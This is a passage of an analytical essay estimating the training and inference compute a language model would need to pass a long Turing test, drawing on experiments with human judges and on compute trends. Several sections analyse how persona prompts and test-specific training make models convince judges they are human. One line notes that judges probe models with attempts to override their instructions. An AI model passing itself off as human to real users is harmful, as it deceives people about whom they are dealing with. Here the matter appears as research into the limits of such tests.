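The compute needed to run a language model is much easier to calculate. At 2 FLOP per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. In the running example, the witness writes 2,000 tokens and reads about as many from the judge. Those 4,000 tokens take 3 × 10^15 FLOP, which a brain at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in about three seconds. It would take five minutes at the low end of his main range and a thirtieth of a second at the high end.

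This assumes that the software stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens. If it reprocessed the whole conversation for every token it wrote, it would need about a thousand times as much compute. The rule also leaves out the compute used to relate each token to the earlier ones, but that adds only a few per cent in a conversation this short.

The models that the 2022 scaling law calls for are mostly much larger than Llama:

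| Model | Parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP for 4,000 tokens | Time for a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 4 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^15 | 3 seconds |
| s = 53 | 2 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 seconds |
| s = 10 | 2 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 27 minutes |
| s = 1 | 2 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 19 days |

At one token per second, close to a good typing speed, the model for s = 10 would run at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is within Carlsmith's range, and the model would have about as many parameters as the brain has synapses. But this match depends on the choice of s, so it does little to confirm either estimate. The model for s = 53 is a hundred times smaller, and the one for s = 1 is a thousand times larger.

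Llama 3.1 did about as well as the human witnesses in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and at one token per second it runs at less than a tenth of the lowest speed in Carlsmith's range. A machine can therefore pass at least some Turing tests without matching the brain's speed. This doesn't mean that Llama can do everything a brain can. During a two-hour interview, a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 7 × 10^18 FLOP, but it is also seeing, moving the fingers and attending to the room, and Carlsmith chose his budget to cover every cognitive task. Llama's low speed in the five-minute games is also no evidence about a two-hour test with expert judges.

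Training the s = 10 model takes about 10^14 times as much arithmetic as one interview, so the arithmetic during the conversation is a small obstacle by comparison. Nvidia's V100, the chip Carlsmith uses as an example, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000 in 2020. Four of them could in theory do the model's arithmetic at typing speed. Memory is a tighter constraint. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 400 terabytes, which would fill 2,000 chips with 200 gigabytes each, and the machine has to read all of it for every token. A design that uses only some of its parameters for each token would reduce the arithmetic and the reading, but not the storage.

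### Doing more work per reply

Training takes so much more compute than the conversation that a developer preparing for a single test would accept much more compute per reply in exchange for a smaller training run. One way to use that extra compute is hidden reasoning, in which the model writes private text before it answers. At the pace of the paired chats described earlier, a witness sends about 160 messages in two hours. If Llama wrote 1,000 private tokens before each one, the interview would take 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP, about 40 times as much as without the reasoning.

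Suppose this reasoning halved the evidence the judge gets from each visible token. Under the 2022 law, achieving the same reduction without reasoning would take 90 times as much training compute. At s = 10, the training requirement would therefore fall from 2 × 10^32 to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, and the model would have about an eighth as many parameters. With 1,000 private tokens per message, the interview would use about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, only five or six times as much as with the larger model without reasoning.

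Whether reasoning would halve the evidence is uncertain. It has helped most in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, but casual talk has no correct answer. Reasoning could still help the witness avoid contradictions by letting it compare each reply with what it said an hour earlier. It is less likely to help with habits of style, which the witness may not notice.

The other way is to write several drafts and send the most human one. Removing a bad habit this way takes little extra compute. The odd phrase in the earlier example, used once in 1,000 tokens, would appear in about 1% of ten-token replies, so discarding those drafts would add only about 1% to the compute. Adding something the model rarely writes takes far more, because choosing among n drafts can't make any particular reply more than n times as likely as it was before. If people give a certain reply once in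 1,000 times and the model gives it once in a million, matching them takes at least 1,000 drafts.

The number of drafts a model needs grows exponentially with the amount of evidence it must remove. At Liu's estimate of 0.14 nats per token for GPT-4, a ten-token reply contains 1.4 nats of evidence, so matching human replies exactly takes at least e^1.4, or about four, drafts. If the model instead drafted whole witness transcripts of 2,000 tokens and chose one, it would need at least e^280 drafts, or more than 10^121. A live conversation requires choosing reply by reply, which is also far more efficient.

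These minimums assume a perfect selector, which would need all of the ideal judge's knowledge. Cotra suggests that a network that recognises departures from human behaviour might need far fewer parameters than one that produces human behaviour. Existing detectors such as GPTZero could also act as selectors. But selection can only remove the signs of a machine that the detector can pick up, and expert judges may look for others.

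Reasoning also takes time, which is limited in a live test. With 160 exchanges in two hours, each lasts 45 seconds, including the judge's reading and typing. Cotra gives typical speeds of four words per second for reading and slightly more than one for typing, so a person needs about two seconds to read a ten-token message and seven to type one. If a 20-second delay arouses no suspicion and the model generates 100 tokens per second, it can write about 2,000 private tokens before answering. Difficult questions allow longer delays, like the 30 seconds that Turing's imaginary witness spent on an addition.

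If the model reasoned without pause for the full two hours, it would write 720,000 tokens, or 360 times the visible text. For Llama, that comes to 6 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a tenth of what a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in the same time. The s = 10 model would need 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s to keep up this pace, about a tenth of the speed of Fugaku, the billion-dollar supercomputer that Carlsmith uses for comparison. The time limit mainly restricts reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, since the model can write several drafts at once on separate chips.

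### A machine that looks up every reply

The most extreme way to replace computation with storage is to store every reply in advance, so that the machine does almost no arithmetic during the test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argued that no behaviour, however sensible, is enough to establish intelligence. His best-known example is a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could say in a conversation of fixed length, such as an hour. At each turn, it looks up the conversation so far in a table and sends the matching reply.

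Turing and Newman objected that the search would take too long, but Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, argues that the table could not physically exist. It needs an entry for every possible conversation, so each additional bit of information from the judge doubles its size. Shieber assumes 5 bits per word and speech at 200 words per minute. Even if every Planck volume, a cube about 10^-35 metres across, could hold one bit, a table the size of the universe would cover only 37 seconds of conversation. Signals also have to travel to the right entry and back, which reduces this to 27 seconds. A table with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre would cover 5.6 seconds. Better technology would help little, because a table a thousand times larger covers only ten more bits, or two words.

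In his summary of the argument, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber concludes that a memorizing machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds". That is true of rapid speech, but typing is slower. In the running example, the judge types 1,500 words in two hours. At that pace, the universe-sized table, which covers about 120 of the judge's words, would last nearly ten minutes, long enough for the common five-minute test. The one-mile table covers about 19 words and would last a minute and a half.

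Both tables are far too small for a two-hour test. At 5 bits per word, the judge's 1,500 words contain 7,500 bits, so the table needs 2^7,500 entries, or about 10^2,258. The universe-sized table holds only about 10^184 bits. Using Chinchilla's 1.69 nats per token for the judge's 2,000 tokens lowers the number of entries to about 10^1,468, which is still far too many. Both counts cover only typical English, and the table would need even more entries to handle a judge who typed nonsense.

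According to *The Mind as Computer*, Block answered the objection about size by saying that his argument requires "only that the machine be logically possible". That is a reasonable defence of a claim about what intelligence means, but a compute estimate concerns machines that somebody could build. Carlsmith excludes giant look-up tables for a similar reason. For his FLOP/s figures, he assumes a realistic amount of memory, enough to keep the processors busy, because a machine with unlimited memory could replace almost any computation with a stored answer.

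## Checking the estimates against Turing tests with human judges

The formula for training compute implies how often judges will identify a given model after reading a given amount of its text, and experimenters can check this prediction. Researchers' Turing tests with human judges have been far shorter than two hours, but long enough to compare models, prompts and lengths of conversation.

### The five-minute games

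Jones and Bergen published the results of their five-minute games in 2025 and added 15-minute games in the journal version of May 2026. The five-minute games involved 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid online workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages, so a typical witness sent only four.

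Every language model received a basic prompt that explained the test and gave it the aim of convincing the judge that it was human. The prompt also supplied things that a human participant would know, such as recent news and the psychology courses then on offer. In some games, the prompt also described the introverted, slang-using persona. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona, and the two models that played it, after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. The table shows how often judges took each machine for the human:

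| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The undergraduates were better judges than the online workers against every machine. They could ask a fellow student about campus slang or places to eat, and they asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the online workers asked more about emotions. But the undergraduates were more accurate whichever type of question they asked, with one exception, so their choice of questions can't fully explain the difference.

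ELIZA's score is hard to reconcile with any theory based on loss. An ideal judge would probably recognise this rule-based chatbot within a message or two, yet it did as well as GPT-4o. Many of the people who chose ELIZA as the human said it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, and one thought an AI would not be so rude.

### What the formula predicts

In these games, the judge collects evidence from two witnesses at once. Under the normal approximation used earlier, if each witness writes k tokens, then

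share of correct verdicts ≈ Φ( √( k × reducible loss / s ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(0) is 50%, which is guessing, and Φ(1) is about 84%.

At ten tokens per message, a witness in a five-minute game writes about 40 tokens, well short of the 170 that Liu's calculation allows GPT-4 at s = 10. The formula therefore implies that a model of this class will go undetected in many five-minute games. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives a reducible loss of about 0.13 nats per token under the 2022 scaling law. By Liu's formula, judges should then be right 76% of the time if s is 10 and 62% if s is 53.

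Working backwards from the results gives the slowdown factor for each group of judges:

| Judges of Llama 3.1 | Prompt | Correct verdicts | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | Basic | 74% | 13 |
| Undergraduates | Persona | 55% | About 400 |
| Online workers | Basic | 53% | About 1,000 |
| Online workers | Persona | 35% | None |

These estimates are rough. With so few games, the 13 could be anything from 5 to 75, and the 400 and the 1,000 could each be as low as 40. The 2024 refit would lower all the values by about 40%, and longer messages would raise them. Still, the value for undergraduates and the basic prompt is close to Liu's range of 5 to 14, which he derived from a different game.

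The formula fails because of the persona. Barnett and Besiroglu expect s to be the same for different models, but here it changes greatly with the prompt, even for the same model and type of judge. Sampling error probably doesn't explain this, because the persona's overall effect was highly significant.

### An experiment in which the machine failed

Temtsin and colleagues ran a test with no time limit and got a very different result. They brought participants to two separate rooms at the University of Canterbury and trained them to use the chat system. Judges identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games (97%).

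This is close to the formula's prediction for games averaging 14 minutes, in which each witness would write roughly 115 to 230 tokens. If GPT-4-Turbo has the reducible loss that Liu estimates for GPT-4, judges with s = 10 should be right 90% to 96% of the time.

Temtsin and colleagues' own data give little support to their suggestion that short time limits may explain why machines did well in earlier studies, since the length of a game had no significant effect on accuracy. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games lasted slightly longer than the average game in Canterbury, and judges still did no better than chance at identifying Llama or GPT-5.

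The prompt is a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student and to make frequent grammatical errors, but also to "answer in formal language for up to two sentences" and to seldom ask questions, which is not how most students chat. In an earlier two-party test that they review, GPT-4 played a young, "kind of sassy" character who knew little and was bad at mathematics, and judges identified it in only 46% of 100 games. That test was shorter and had only one witness per game, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference between 46% and 97%.

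In another three-party test in their review, the judge identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. This agrees with the Canterbury result, but ten games is a small sample. Together, the experiments suggest that judges usually identify GPT-4 when it has no carefully chosen persona, as the formula predicts for s of about 10.

### Three times the length

A model must cut its reducible loss to a third to do as well in a conversation three times as long. Under the 2022 law, this takes 3^6.5, or about 1,250, times the training compute. Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, but it is very unlikely to have been close to that, since the biggest runs of 2025 used only somewhere above 10^26 FLOP.

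Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute games with 205 online workers, who completed 396 games. Nobody could stop early, and the median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested GPT-5 instead. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56% when the models used the persona. They took ELIZA for the human in 17% of games.

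Llama offers the cleanest comparison because the same model played the same persona at both lengths, with no extra training compute. Judges were right 44% of the time after 15 minutes, whereas s = 10 predicts 88% and even s = 53 predicts 70%.

The formula's prediction is much more accurate for ELIZA. The online workers had identified it in 73% of the five-minute games. If evidence builds up steadily, 2.75 times as many messages should raise this to 84%, and the observed rate was 83%. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the two observed rates come from only 73 and 95 games. But we would expect such agreement if judges were reading ELIZA's replies correctly and adding up what they learned.

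Online workers judging Llama were right only 35% of the time in the five-minute games. If they had kept misreading the evidence in the same way, their accuracy should have fallen to about 27% in the 15-minute games, but it rose to 44%. The increase from 35% is not quite statistically significant, but 44% is further above 27% than chance would usually produce. Extra time may therefore have helped some judges see through the persona. Judges of Llama were also more accurate in the longer five-minute games, which hints at the same effect, but in the 15-minute games the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

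GPT-5's 59% is also lower than the 76% that GPT-4.5 reached with online workers. Temtsin and colleagues note that either the change of model or the longer game could explain this. Llama's share fell by nine percentage points with no change of model, so the longer game probably explains part of GPT-5's lower share. If a machine's advantage shrinks when the game lengthens from five minutes to 15, it could disappear or reverse in two hours, but two game lengths are too few to extrapolate from.

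### How judges come to prefer the machine

No positive slowdown factor can describe judges who are right less than half the time. Jones and Bergen explain such results by saying that judges compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and of an AI, either of which may be wrong.

The earlier equations can be adapted to this. Let q be the machine's real probabilities, as before, and let p* and q* be what the judge believes about people and machines. When the machine is writing, the average evidence that the judge collects for "machine" is

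Σ q(x) ln( q*(x) / p*(x) ) = D(q‖p*) − D(q‖q*)

This is negative whenever the machine's writing is closer to the judge's idea of a person than to the judge's idea of a machine.

Suppose a judge believes that people write 50% of their messages without capital letters and machines write 5% of theirs that way, but the true rates are 30% for people and 90% for a machine with a slang-using persona. Each of the machine's messages then gives the judge an average of 2.0 nats of evidence for "person", while each of the real person's gives only 0.24. An ideal judge, who knew the true rates, would get an average of 0.8 nats of evidence for "machine" from each of the machine's messages. A persona can therefore make a model harder for a human judge to recognise even though it makes the model easier for an ideal judge to recognise.

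More training compute lowers the reducible loss but doesn't directly change what judges believe. Judges can revise those beliefs quickly, and Jones and Bergen expect results to change as people's expectations of machines change. A judge who had read transcripts of the persona would start with a better q*, and the machine would lose this advantage.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how much evidence about its source a text contains and how much of that evidence judges use. People and models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 human judges then saw pairs of answers, one by a person and one by a model. In half of the tasks, judges had to pick the human answer, and in the other half, the AI's.

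A simple statistical classifier, using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, could tell GPT-4's answers from human ones 98% of the time and GPT-5's 92.5% of the time. Human judges' performance dropped much more between the two models. Zhao and colleagues report it as d′, a measure of sensitivity that is zero for guessing. When judges had to pick the AI's answer, d′ fell from 1.36 for GPT-4 to 0.77 for GPT-5. When they had to pick the human one, as in most Turing tests, it fell from 1.10 to 0.27.

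Under the normal approximation, the evidence a judge uses is proportional to the square of d′. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the evidence available to the classifier roughly halved, while the evidence that people used fell to a third in one task and to a seventeenth in the other. If other kinds of text behave the same way, s rises as models improve, and a formula with a constant s overestimates the compute needed to fool lay judges. However, the judges saw single written answers and could not follow up on anything suspicious, as they could in a conversation.

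### What the persona supplied

The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and Llama's by 18. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate was only 15 points higher than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4.5 was a newer and more capable model. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either GPT model, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the win rate rose for each tenfold increase in compute.

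The scaling law can be used to estimate roughly how much compute a prompt can replace. Among the undergraduates, the persona reduced correct verdicts on Llama from 74% to 55%, which cuts the evidence that judges used by a factor of about 30. Achieving the same cut by lowering the loss would take several billion times the training compute. If sampling error exaggerated the persona's effect and the true figure was 64%, it would still take about 1,500 times the training compute.

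A few paragraphs of instructions can do this because a persona reverses some of the effects of chat training. The scaling law predicts the loss of a model trained only to imitate text. Developers then train chat models further to be helpful, polite and thorough, which makes their writing less like ordinary human chat. The loss that Liu derives for GPT-4 is therefore probably too low for the chat version.

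In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people compared real Reddit threads with imitations of the same length and structure, written by models whose only instruction was to behave like Reddit users. Readers picked the real thread 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the imitation, but only 56% of the time when Llama 3 70B, a freely available model with 70 billion parameters, had written it. The most successful readers most often said that tone had given the machines away, followed by formality. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had optimised GPT-4o for reliability and safety, while Llama may have been trained on more social media. If so, the choice of training text and the later chat training mattered more than general ability here too.

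A chat model also has to suppress knowledge that most people lack. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge. In principle, training to a low loss already teaches this, since a model that predicts people well also predicts that most of them won't know the capital of Burkina Faso. But chat training rewards correct answers, and a larger model has more of them to suppress.

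The basic prompt told the models their aim, but they still did not work out how to achieve it. Bergen takes this to mean that the models can appear human but are less able to figure out what that requires. This weakness may be temporary, because a more capable model could infer a suitable persona for itself. Scaling would then indirectly provide what people now write into the prompt. The 15-minute games could have tested this, but GPT-5 played only with the persona.

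Jones and Bergen argue that the persona is more than a trick. They say superficial faults can make a model fail, but superficial strengths are not enough to make it pass, since it has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This is persuasive for Llama and GPT-4.5, which could keep up a conversation once the obvious signs of a machine were gone. It is less persuasive in general, because ELIZA beat a real person in nearly a quarter of its games.

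### Training for the test, or living a human life

These results give some support to the view that passing depends mainly on training a model for the test. A developer would start from text that suits an invented biography, reward the model for sounding human rather than being helpful, and add realistic typing. Jones and Bergen think such training could produce the persona's behaviour without any prompt. On this view, the Direct Approach requires enormous compute because it applies a general law to a narrow task.

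*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a machine could imitate a particular person. A judge chatted with two participants who both claimed to be somebody the judge knew. The machine drew on ten years of one author's private messages. When it competed with the author's friends at imitating the author, judges chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the real author, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Judges would have needed 15 correct out of 20 to do significantly better than guessing, so the study shows only that the imitation was not obviously bad. Rounds lasted at most ten minutes, and the participants discussed set problems such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

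Earlier work that Wellyanto and colleagues review is less encouraging. One project found that current methods fail to fool the acquaintances of the person being imitated, although they do far better against strangers. It also found that further training on the person's messages captured everyday style better, while looking up relevant messages worked better for opinions and preferences. A strong test uses strangers, so the machine can invent the person it plays. But over two hours, that invented person needs a consistent style and opinions that fit together as a real person's do.

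The cognitive scientist Robert French, one of the critics whom Mitropolsky and colleagues cite, argued in 1990 that no such preparation would be enough. In his view, only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass a searching Turing test. His example questions concern associations that people have but never learned as facts. A judge might invent a word, such as "flugly", and ask how well it would suit a film star as a surname or a teddy bear as a name. People's answers come from a lifetime of hearing words, handling things and meeting other people. In French's version of the test, the judge surveys people beforehand and checks whether the witness's answers fit theirs.

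Such questions could distinguish the machine from a person very quickly. Suppose people's ratings of a name on a ten-point scale average 5 and the machine's average 6, both with a standard deviation of 2. Each rating then provides 1²/(2 × 2²), or 0.125 nats, of evidence. An ideal judge would need about 18 ratings to reach 10-to-1 odds, and a two-hour interview has room for about 160 exchanges. The machine could therefore fail even if its average loss were within the limit of 0.00115 nats per token.

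In terms of the scaling law, French's claim is that the loss of a machine without human experience has a floor above the true entropy of human text, which no amount of compute can lower. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove a related result for their generalised test, that an imitator can have all the ability it needs and still fail for lack of exposure. In their example, a judge asks for a password that every genuine member of its kind knows. If the imitator is allowed to question a genuine member first, it learns the password and can imitate perfectly.

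Training on human text gives a language model that kind of preparation, because the text contains traces of many associations that nobody ever stated as facts. French's argument is therefore much weaker against a model trained on trillions of words than against the hand-written programs of 1990. It still holds for associations that leave no trace in writing, and it is unclear how many there are.

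The experiments offer only indirect evidence about this. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective tactics, probably because people have written so much about love, weather and the wind on their faces. A model can use those descriptions to say how love feels, but French's questions ask for a quick judgment about something that nobody has described. None of these experiments had judges survey people beforehand and put the same questions to a machine, although this would be cheap. A developer could also train a model on survey answers like these, which would help more with familiar kinds of question than with new ones.

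The persona results support the "training for the test" view for short games with lay judges. French's argument is about judges who know what to ask and have time to ask it, and none of the experiments had such judges.

### What a strong test would add

No published experiment appears to meet the rules of the long Metaculus test. The longest fixed time limit among the tests described here is 15 minutes, and the judges were laypeople. Models more capable than GPT-5 have since appeared, and these studies did not test them in live games with human judges.

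The effect of time is the least known. A witness in one of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games writes about 110 tokens, which is roughly a twentieth of the running example and too little to test whether a machine remembers what it said an hour ago. Removing the time limit would not fix this, because lay judges do not use the time they have. Temtsin and colleagues calculate that 44 minutes would have covered about 97% of their games between a man and a woman, which were the slower ones. In a pilot study by Wellyanto and colleagues, judges had twenty minutes and consistently decided within ten.

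More text may also stop helping a judge who gets tired or loses track of the conversation. Bouleimen and colleagues found no significant overall effect of discussion length. Readers were most accurate with eight comments and close to chance with sixteen, but only their accuracy with eight differed significantly from their accuracy with one. A two-hour test would need rewards or training to keep judges attentive.

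The evidence on expert judges is mixed. Among Jones and Bergen's participants, knowledge of language models did not predict accuracy at either length. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, but no better at picking out the human one. Familiarity seems to teach people what machine text looks like, but they may not apply that knowledge when asked who is human. Russell and colleagues tested five experienced readers who did far better than either group, but they judged articles, not chat. Nobody has tested such readers in a live game against a machine with a good persona.

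Having a background in common with the human witness may help a judge as much as technical expertise. The undergraduates shared campus life with their witnesses and did better than the online workers. In the long Metaculus test, the judges and human witnesses are all AI experts, so the judges can question witnesses closely about AI. This should help the judges, but language models also answer questions about AI well, and the machine would no longer have to give less expert answers to seem human.

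Odd questions, such as nonsense or attempts to override the model's instructions, look promising but have barely been tested. They worked in the five-minute games but may not work against a machine built to pass, because its developers would expect experts to use them and could train it to respond as a puzzled person would.

Group conversations would add another demand, because judges could watch how a witness reacts to other people, which they can't do in an interview. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and 19 language models met in chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Afterwards, everyone had to say which of the others were human, without knowing how many there were. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people, but the experiment was small and the chats were short.

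The compute estimate could therefore be too high or too low. Lay judges facing a good persona can have an s in the hundreds or none at all, and current models pass against them with far less compute than the formula gives for s = 10. The results that fit an s of about 10 come from undergraduates and from judges in Canterbury, who faced machines without a carefully chosen persona. Experts with two hours, prepared questions and some practice should notice more than either group. If their s were 5 instead of 10, the compute required for the running example under the 2022 law would rise about 90-fold, from 2 × 10^32 to 2 × 10^34 FLOP.

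## Whether training runs can reach the required compute

Under the 2022 scaling law, the running example requires 4 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute if the judge's slowdown factor s is 53, 2 × 10^32 if s is 10, and 6 × 10^38 if the judge is ideal. The 2024 refit lowers the first two figures to about 10^26 and 10^30. The largest training run with a published estimate, for SpaceXAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Under the refit, that is enough for s = 53, but s = 10 requires about 2,000 times as much.

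### The largest runs so far

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, so there are no reliable figures for the closed models of 2026. Press reports allow a rough calculation for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the training run used 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* identifies them as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip can theoretically perform about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and training typically achieves about 40% of that speed. On those assumptions, the run used 8 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, or up to twice that if OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic.

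Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That trend describes the largest runs, which don't always produce the best models. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each whole-numbered GPT had previously used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its main training stage would have needed 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

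Safety concerns have also interrupted training. 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, describes Astra as OpenAI's largest training project so far. Yicai, the same Chinese news site, had reported in August that OpenAI was pausing frontier training for two weeks because its safety systems could not keep up. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 6% in two weeks, so pauses matter to this comparison only if they last many months.

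### What one site can do

The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and now serves as a unit for comparing data centres. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one model for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) at 40% of its theoretical speed, it would perform

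1.5 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

An estimate based on electricity gives a similar answer. Nvidia's chief executive expects OpenAI's next model to use 400,000 chips, which Infobae calculates would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site could run about 340,000 Blackwell chips and perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Using 8-bit arithmetic could double both this figure and the one for Colossus 2, bringing the latter to about 10^28 FLOP. Epoch's estimate of 10^28 FLOP for a one-gigawatt site, mentioned at the start, is higher because it is based on the more efficient chips of about 2030.

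One present-day site could therefore supply the compute for s = 53 under either version of the law, even with 2022 methods. The cost would also be manageable. Infobae's estimate for Astra, $500 million to $1 billion, assumes $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour. At $3 an hour and the speeds above, a dollar buys about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which gives:

| Slowdown factor and law | Training compute (FLOP) | Sites like Colossus 2, for 100 days | Cost |
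|---|---|---|---|
| s = 53, refit | 10^26 | 0.02 | $80 million |
| s = 53, 2022 law | 4 × 10^27 | 0.8 | $3 billion |
| s = 10, refit | 10^30 | 200 | $800 billion |
| s = 10, 2022 law | 2 × 10^32 | 40,000 | $170 trillion |
| s = 1, 2022 law | 6 × 10^38 | 10^11 | $5 × 10^20 |

### Money, power, chips and time

OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Either company could afford a $3 billion run. An $800 billion run would take about 16 years of OpenAI's compute spending at the 2026 rate, and a $170 trillion run would cost more than the world's annual economic output. Companies also can't devote their whole compute budget to one run. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to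 serving users, and Epoch AI found that most of its 2024 compute went to experiments.

Higher spending has driven most of the growth in training compute. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, while a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Multiplied together, these rates account for the fivefold annual growth in compute. If spending levelled off, cheaper chips alone would raise compute by only about 50% a year.

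Electricity is a harder limit for s = 10. At 3 × 10^27 FLOP per gigawatt, the refit's requirement takes about 330 gigawatts for 100 days, roughly a tenth of the world's average electricity generation, and the 2022 law's takes nearly 20 times world generation. The largest site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Developers can also combine separate clusters. OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, said the company had to do this for GPT-4.5 because no single cluster was big enough.

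In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If they did nothing else, those chips would take about five years to perform 10^30 FLOP and a thousand years to perform 2 × 10^32. The computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest runs is growing fivefold. Astra's 100,000 chips equal about 250,000 H100s, less than 2% of the January stock. If that share doubled every year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world within about six years, so fivefold growth can't continue much longer than that. The share has some room to grow at first, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

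Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI suggests that runs may stop getting longer around 2027, because a developer who trains for too long could do better by starting later with improved chips and methods. Growth would then slow from about 5 times a year to 3, unless developers added chips faster. Even extending a run from 100 days to a full year would supply only 3.7 times the compute.

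### The supply of human text

Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2024) puts the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10^14. Under the 2022 law, s = 53 requires 4 × 10^14 tokens, a third more than the stock, and s = 10 requires 10^17, more than 300 times the stock. Under the refit, s = 53 requires about 16 trillion tokens, close to what Meta used for Llama 3.1, and s = 10 requires about five times the stock.

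A larger model can make up for missing text, but only to a point, because the third term of the scaling law depends on the number of tokens alone. With 3 × 10^14 tokens, this term is 0.036 nats per token under the 2022 law, so even an infinitely large model would have three times the reducible loss allowed for s = 10, which is about 0.0115. Under the refit, the term is 0.0106, just inside that limit. The compute required then rises from 10^30 to about 4 × 10^31 FLOP, because so little room is left for the error due to model size. For s = 53, the shortage barely matters, because a slightly larger model compensates for it.

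These calculations assume that the developer can obtain the whole stock and uses each token once. Repeating text helps for a few passes but can't replace 300 times as much new text. New human writing would help more. OpenAI's products have around a billion users, and if each typed 100 tokens a day, the company would receive about 4 × 10^13 tokens a year, more than a tenth of the public stock. This text would resemble an interview more than most web pages do, although people may write differently to a chatbot than to a stranger.

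Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* suggests that developers could also use compute to generate nearly unlimited synthetic data (text written by models). This works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results and discard mistakes. Synthetic data is less suitable when the aim is to match human text, because a model trained on another model's output learns to predict that model instead of people.

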